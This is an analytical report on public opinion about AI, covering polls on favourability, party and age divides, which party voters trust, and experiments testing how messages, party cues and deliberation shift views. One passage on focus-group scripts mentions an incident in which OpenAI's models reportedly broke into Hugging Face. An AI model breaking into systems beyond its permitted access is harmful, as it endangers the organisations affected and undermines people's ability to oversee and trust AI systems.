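In a September 2026 Navigator Research survey, 42 percent of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51 percent didn't, for a net score of −9. By early October, 46 percent did and 45 percent didn't, for a net score of +1.

Republicans' net score rose from −1 to +15 in the same month, returning close to its December 2025 level of +17. Men aged 55 and over followed the same path, from +10 to −10 and back to +12. The simplest explanation is that the alarming news of late summer pushed these groups away from their usual view and they then returned to it. Chance may also have exaggerated the swing, since Navigator interviews different people each time and the groups are small.

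Navigator Research notes that the recovery followed Trump's meeting with AI executives, where he signed an order renaming AI "Super Intelligence". This could have reassured Republicans, but 59 percent of Americans had heard little or nothing about the order, and Republicans may have returned to their old loyalties without his influence.

Republicans' opinion barely changed over ten months, but a swing like this can mislead anyone who reads only one poll. In September it would have looked as if Republicans had joined others in worrying about AI, and in October as if Trump had talked them out of it.

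### Do people's views line up?

Annenberg asked how AI would affect 13 areas of life, covering some in early 2026 and the rest in the summer. In all 13, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect harm. The difference ranged from 4 points for medical research to 21 for the environment, and was 16 for jobs. This consistency suggests that views of AI are beginning to divide by party.

Party may matter most on the environment, because it was a partisan issue long before AI. The parties were closer in an earlier poll, though the question was different. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* found in 2025 that 37 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans thought AI would do the environment more harm than good. The fracking debate began similarly, with people judging a new technology by their existing views on energy.

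Party is still a poor predictor of how worried a person is about AI. The research group Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. Its model, based mostly on demographic traits, explained only 8 percent of the variation in concern. Both parties have many people who are worried and many who are relaxed.

People's views on regulation are also only loosely related to their expectations of AI. Among those who thought AI's impact on the country would be very negative, 83 percent said the government had done too little to regulate it, but so did 43 percent of those who thought the impact would be very positive. If the debate were fully aligned, few enthusiasts would want stricter rules.

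Naming politicians makes the division much larger. In the early 2026 survey, 73 percent of Democrats said Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, compared with 8 percent of Republicans. This 65-point gap was the smallest among the eight issues tested, while the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. Twenty-four percent of Americans thought the two would have done about the same on AI, the highest figure for any issue.

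Levendusky takes this as a sign that AI has stayed relatively free of partisanship, and compared with immigration, it has. But in the same survey, the gap on whether government had done too little was only 24 points. Many people who agree about regulation in the abstract will apparently disagree when asked to judge their own party's leader on it. If AI becomes a central campaign issue, pollsters and candidates will constantly attach party leaders' names to it.

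### Which party do voters trust on AI?

Polls taken in 2026 don't agree on which party voters trust more to handle AI.

| Poll | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Chose neither party (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, April | 51 | 46 | 3 |
| New York Times/Siena, September | 40 | 42 | 18 |
| Quinnipiac, September | 42 | 29 | 29 |
| Navigator, October | 32 | 23 | 45 |
| AP-NORC, September | 23 | 21 | 56 |

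The last column is what remains after subtracting the first two, so it counts everyone who didn't choose a party, whether they trusted both equally, trusted neither or weren't sure. Almost everyone in the Fox poll chose a party, and Fox News (2026) said the Democrats' small lead was not a clear advantage. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent said they trusted neither party.

*Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that AI was the only issue on which Republicans led in the Times/Siena poll, but their lead was within the margin of error. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* gave Democrats a 13-point lead. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* also describes a significant Democratic advantage. Democrats probably had a modest lead in autumn 2026, but it may owe more to Trump's general unpopularity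 than to anything they had said about AI.

In Quinnipiac's poll, 16 percent had no opinion about the parties on AI, compared with 4 to 6 percent on the six other issues. Navigator Research found that 44 percent trusted neither party on AI or didn't know, compared with 20 percent on immigration. Voters have not settled on which party to trust on AI, which supports Levendusky's view that politicians could still persuade them. But even if a party won them over, voters wouldn't necessarily accept whatever policy it proposed.

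### Young people have caught up with their grandparents

The national percentage of people more concerned than excited about AI has stayed flat, but Pew's figures by age show how much opinion has shifted.

| | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Since 2023, concern has risen by 13 points among people under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. The youngest adults were the least worried group in 2021, but their level of concern is now close to that of the oldest.

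On some questions, age divides people more than party does. In Annenberg's summer survey, 47 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to harm the country, compared with 30 percent of those over 65. This 17-point gap is more than three times the party gap on the same question. Eom and colleagues similarly found that 57 percent of people aged 18 to 25 gave AI one of the two highest risk ratings, compared with 44 percent of those over 65. But age hardly affects views on regulation. Roughly 70 percent of both the youngest and the oldest adults think the government has neglected it.

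In Quinnipiac's March survey, the generation born between 1997 and 2008 was the most likely to claim a good knowledge of AI, and 81 percent of them expected it to reduce the number of jobs. They also have most of their working lives ahead of them. Their fear of AI doesn't come from ignorance. This is another problem for the deficit model, which predicts that the best-informed generation will be the least worried.

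If people form lasting beliefs in their youth, as some research on changing attitudes suggests, today's young adults may still be wary of AI in middle age. But their concern has risen every year since 2024, so their views haven't settled yet. Their worry could also turn into party loyalty. In the Times/Siena poll, voters under 30 trusted Democrats over Republicans on AI by 32 points, while those aged 45 to 64 preferred Republicans by 15. Young voters may favour Democrats on most issues, though, so AI itself may not be the reason for their preference.

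### Other countries

Most of the repeated surveys are American. In Britain, YouGov had tracked for six years which dangers people thought were the most likely threats to human survival. The share naming AI then rose by 10 points in 2023, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023). The increase came after ChatGPT had become widely known and experts had begun publicly warning of extinction, so British opinion was open enough then for events or warnings to change it. An increase in one year can't show whether the new worry lasted or whether it divided people by party.

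Worry about AI differs greatly between countries. In a Pew survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, about half of Americans and Italians said they were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with only 16 percent of South Koreans. People in all three countries can use many of the same chatbots, so the technology alone can't explain a difference that large.

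## Whether arguments and party signals still change views on AI

Americans' views on AI shifted during 2026, but polls can't show whether arguments caused the shift. In most experiments with messages about AI, people's views moved toward the message they had just read or watched.

### Messages about danger

In early tests in December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that wants more people to know about extinction risk, showed articles and videos about AI to 500 Americans and Dutch people. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 percent to 20.3 percent.

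The nonprofit tested seven more items on 350 Americans in April 2023, 50 per item. Before and after seeing their item, participants listed the three causes of extinction they thought most likely. The table's first column of figures shows how many people added AI to their list or moved it up.

| Item | Added AI or ranked it higher (%) | Rise in estimated chance of extinction (points) | Rise in concern (0–10 scale) |
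|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | 52 | 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell | 48 | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC, with the psychologist Gary Marcus | 48 | 9 | 1.3 |
| Time, by the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48 | 11 | 1.3 |
| Time, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | Not given | 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News article | About 30 | 4 | 0.9 |
| Fox News video | About 30 | 8 | 0.7 |

These figures probably overstate the effect. The study had no comparison group, and participants answered the same questions just before and after seeing the material, so they could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find. Someone who has just watched a video about AI will also think of AI when listing dangers. The nonprofit suggests that trusted outlets persuade people better, but the items differed in content as well as outlet. The Fox video, for example, was about the White House's response to concerns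 about AI.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the common complaint that extinction warnings draw attention away from present problems such as biased software. In three experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about catastrophe, about AI's immediate effects on society or about its benefits. The catastrophe headlines increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms, which remained much higher. The experiments couldn't test whether editors who run stories about extinction drop stories about present harms.

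Longer messages can change people's views more than short ones. In an experiment in May 2024, about 3,000 Americans read a one-sentence definition of AI, and over half of them then read a mock news article of about 400 words. One version praised AI's effects on jobs, health care, safety and education, and the other criticized them. On a seven-point scale, the favourable article improved people's expectations of AI by 0.4 points and the critical one worsened them by 0.8. The critical article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.2 points, while the favourable one didn't reduce it. In an earlier experiment, a single sentence for or against AI changed support for developing it by at most three percentage points.

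The researchers in the 2024 study excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article. This removed people unwilling to read it from the two groups given articles, but similar people could stay in the comparison group. Outside an experiment, many people skip such articles, so the effect on the whole public would be smaller.

Frightening people may also be a poor way to win support for AI regulation. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, a summary of an Oxford master's dissertation, reports a study of 1,200 Americans. Fear and a credible message made people see more risk, but their support for regulation seemed to depend even more on whether they were convinced it would work.

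Arguments about subjects other than extinction can also change views on AI. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) told some of 2,142 Americans about AI's environmental benefits and others about its environmental harms. The two messages moved support for regulating AI in opposite directions, and who delivered them made little difference.

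### Do concrete harms work better?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that extinction warnings don't get people to act. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers nobody has experienced. They admit they inferred these reasons from research on other subjects.

To find out what might work instead, the researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four messages and asked which would make them most and least likely to take an action such as signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Extinction came last overall, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly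 to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

The survey measured which messages people preferred, not whether any of them changed an opinion or led to a signature. Because respondents had to choose between themes, one of the six had to come last even if all were persuasive. The four authors work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public awareness of AI risk. They know a lot about mobilizing people, but they also have a professional interest in finding that better messages can build a movement.

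More broadly, they hope that anger about everyday harms will lead to laws, such as mandatory safety testing, that also protect against catastrophe. They concede that politicians might stop at parental controls for chatbots.

Extinction warnings may become more persuasive once people can connect them to a real event. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which the research firm measured reactions to scripts for and against safety rules. In late July, the script for safety rules cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, the firm replaced those warnings with an account of how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like scaremongering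 in July now seemed plausible to them.

Nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the break-in, because Engagious gives no participant numbers and changed other parts of the script at the same time. In the August version, it acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it called AI dehumanizing instead of claiming that it makes people dumber. Still, conservatives were willing to listen, and they accepted specific measures, such as a duty to report incidents, more readily than "more regulation". In the first round, participants had supported six such measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

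### What happens when a party's name is attached?

The most direct test of party signals would describe an AI policy to all participants but tell only half of them that Trump, or a leading Democrat, supports it. Few such experiments have been done on AI, though they are common for other issues. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking* reports that Americans adjusted their positions to match Trump's, but that Republicans were less willing to follow him to a liberal position on an issue that mattered to them personally. Jain reports that few voters treat AI as a top issue, so few Republicans would have that reason not to follow Trump on it.

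A field experiment on farming more closely resembles a dispute about technology. The Trump and Biden administrations had both endorsed spraying citrus trees with antibiotics, so researchers could truthfully attribute the endorsement to either one while keeping the scientific arguments the same. Among 5,566 participants, support for spraying was 26 percent lower when the endorsement came from the party they opposed. If people respond to AI policy in the same way, a safety test would lose some Democrats' support if Trump's officials ordered it, and some Republicans' support if a Democratic administration did.

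Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, varied party labels in a survey on AI, but attached the labels to election candidates. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank. Each respondent heard that either the Democrat or the Republican in their district held a particular position on AI, and said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate.

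Supporters of both parties liked candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Trump wanted to block state AI laws. Republican voters in the 17 most Republican states turned against Republican candidates who agreed with him, but Republican voters in Democratic states favoured such candidates. This suggests that Republicans don't automatically accept a position because their party's candidate holds it. But the institute opposes blocking state laws, and Toscano and Stone grouped the states this way only after noticing differences among Republicans. They also advise readers to take what people say about switching their vote "with a grain of salt".

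The same survey asked people whether they agreed with quotations, without naming the speakers. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV's statement that AI's builders should exercise moral discernment, while 32 percent agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen's statement that AI may be the best thing civilization has created. The survey could have measured how much the speaker matters by showing the names to half the respondents.

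In another experiment, reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), Americans read that one party's candidates had used AI to deceive voters. The party lost no significant support, even among its opponents, but participants became more supportive of strict AI rules. However, the experiment linked the party to a misuse of AI rather than to a policy.

Polls offer weaker evidence because nobody assigns the labels at random. *What voters want on AI from Trump* (2024) reports that 30 percent of Biden voters and 31 percent of Trump voters wanted the strictest form of AI regulation. Yet Republicans were much keener than Democrats to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. *Support for AI Development* (2024) found in daily polling that Republicans were more supportive of AI development than Democrats starting in December 2024, just after their party won the presidency and both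 houses of Congress. People may trust a powerful technology more when their own party is in charge, but the polling can't rule out other causes.

### The predicted battle over jobs

*New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, July 2026) reported that politicians could easily exploit public divisions over AI's economic effects. The article describes *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, for which Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians whether AI would help workers or replace them, and how it would affect things such as prices.

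The researchers then grouped people by their patterns of answers, and *Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) describes the four groups they found. Complementers think AI will help workers do their jobs, substituters think it will replace them, sceptics doubt that it will have the effects people predict, and uncertains don't know. Substituters were more likely to want taxes on automation, strict AI regulation and limits on immigration. These beliefs were also associated with how people voted.

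The study therefore found an existing split. It did not test whether politicians could create or widen one, so the coming battle is a prediction. The data are also from November 2023, before the parties' levels of worry about AI changed, so the beliefs may line up with party differently now.

More recent evidence suggests that AI's effect on jobs could divide the parties. *The Politics of AI* finds that Democrats use AI more often than Republicans, mainly because of their education and the kind of work they do. But education and work don't explain why Democrats and Republicans differ in how likely they think they are to lose their jobs to AI.

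Magistro plans to track these beliefs in four surveys of 2,000 people over 18 months, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*. An experiment registered as *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, which was due to end in November 2026, tests whether people care about different consequences of AI depending on which part of their identity they are thinking about. Its results are not yet available.

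### What happens when people deliberate

In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answers a survey, reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then takes the survey again. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran one on AI for Meta in October 2023, with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. After the discussions, more of them thought AI had a positive impact.

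Participants in the British discussions of GM crops and the workshops on fracking became warier, so deliberation doesn't always push people in the same direction. The agenda may explain some of the difference. Meta's participants discussed how chatbots should behave, including whether they should act like humans, which is much less alarming than losing control of AI.

Other exercises on AI show less about whether people change their minds. The citizens' panels in Belgium and England produced recommendations, and Anthropic's online exercise produced rules for a chatbot. None of these, nor Meta's, was designed to test whether Republicans and Democrats move closer together on AI risk.

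Deliberation has narrowed party gaps on other subjects. In September 2019, the Stanford researchers brought 523 American voters together for a weekend near Dallas. Democrats and Republicans moved closer on most of the proposals where they had been furthest apart. For example, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79 to 40 percent.

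A similar result on AI would be encouraging, but it wouldn't prove that opinion was still open in everyday life. A weekend of discussion changed many people's answers on immigration, even though it was already one of the most polarized subjects in American politics. People may change their minds in a well-run meeting but ignore the same argument from a politician on television.

The Program for Public Consultation (2025), a research group at the University of Maryland, gave Americans background information and arguments for and against several AI regulations in a 20-minute survey. CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that majorities in both parties were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation but still supported the proposals. The results show what people thought after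 reading the arguments, but not how much their views had changed.

### Why a change of mind is hard to interpret

New information can still change opinions on AI, but the experiments mostly measured opinions minutes after people saw a message. The Existential Risk Observatory didn't follow up with its participants, though it cites earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects last. The brief dip in Republicans' favourability towards AI in September 2026 may have been a similarly temporary reaction.

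Many people will also never hear the message. Suppose an argument changes the minds of 10 percent of those who hear it, half of those people keep their new opinion, and a fifth of the public hears it. National opinion then moves by one percentage point. A president's remark may be less persuasive than a careful article but reach far more people.

The May 2024 experiment gave each person only one side of the argument, so it can't show how people would respond to hearing both, as they usually do in public debate. An average can also hide movement in opposite directions, as it did in Kahan's nanotechnology experiment, so researchers testing whether a message about AI will divide the public need to report its effects on each party separately.

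If a warning about AI can change someone's mind in ten minutes, a party leader may be able to change it back. While people are still open to arguments, both scientists who want to explain the risks and politicians who want to turn AI into a party issue have an opportunity to influence them.

Some strategists are already testing messages about AI. Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, surveyed 6,594 people in March and found them almost evenly split between optimism and pessimism about AI's development. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), a critique from a think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, points out that the poll also looked for the statements about AI that would most increase support for Democrats. Even if such a message wins votes, it may lead Republicans to see AI's dangers as a Democratic cause and provoke the kind of backlash Merkley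 and Stecula described on climate change.
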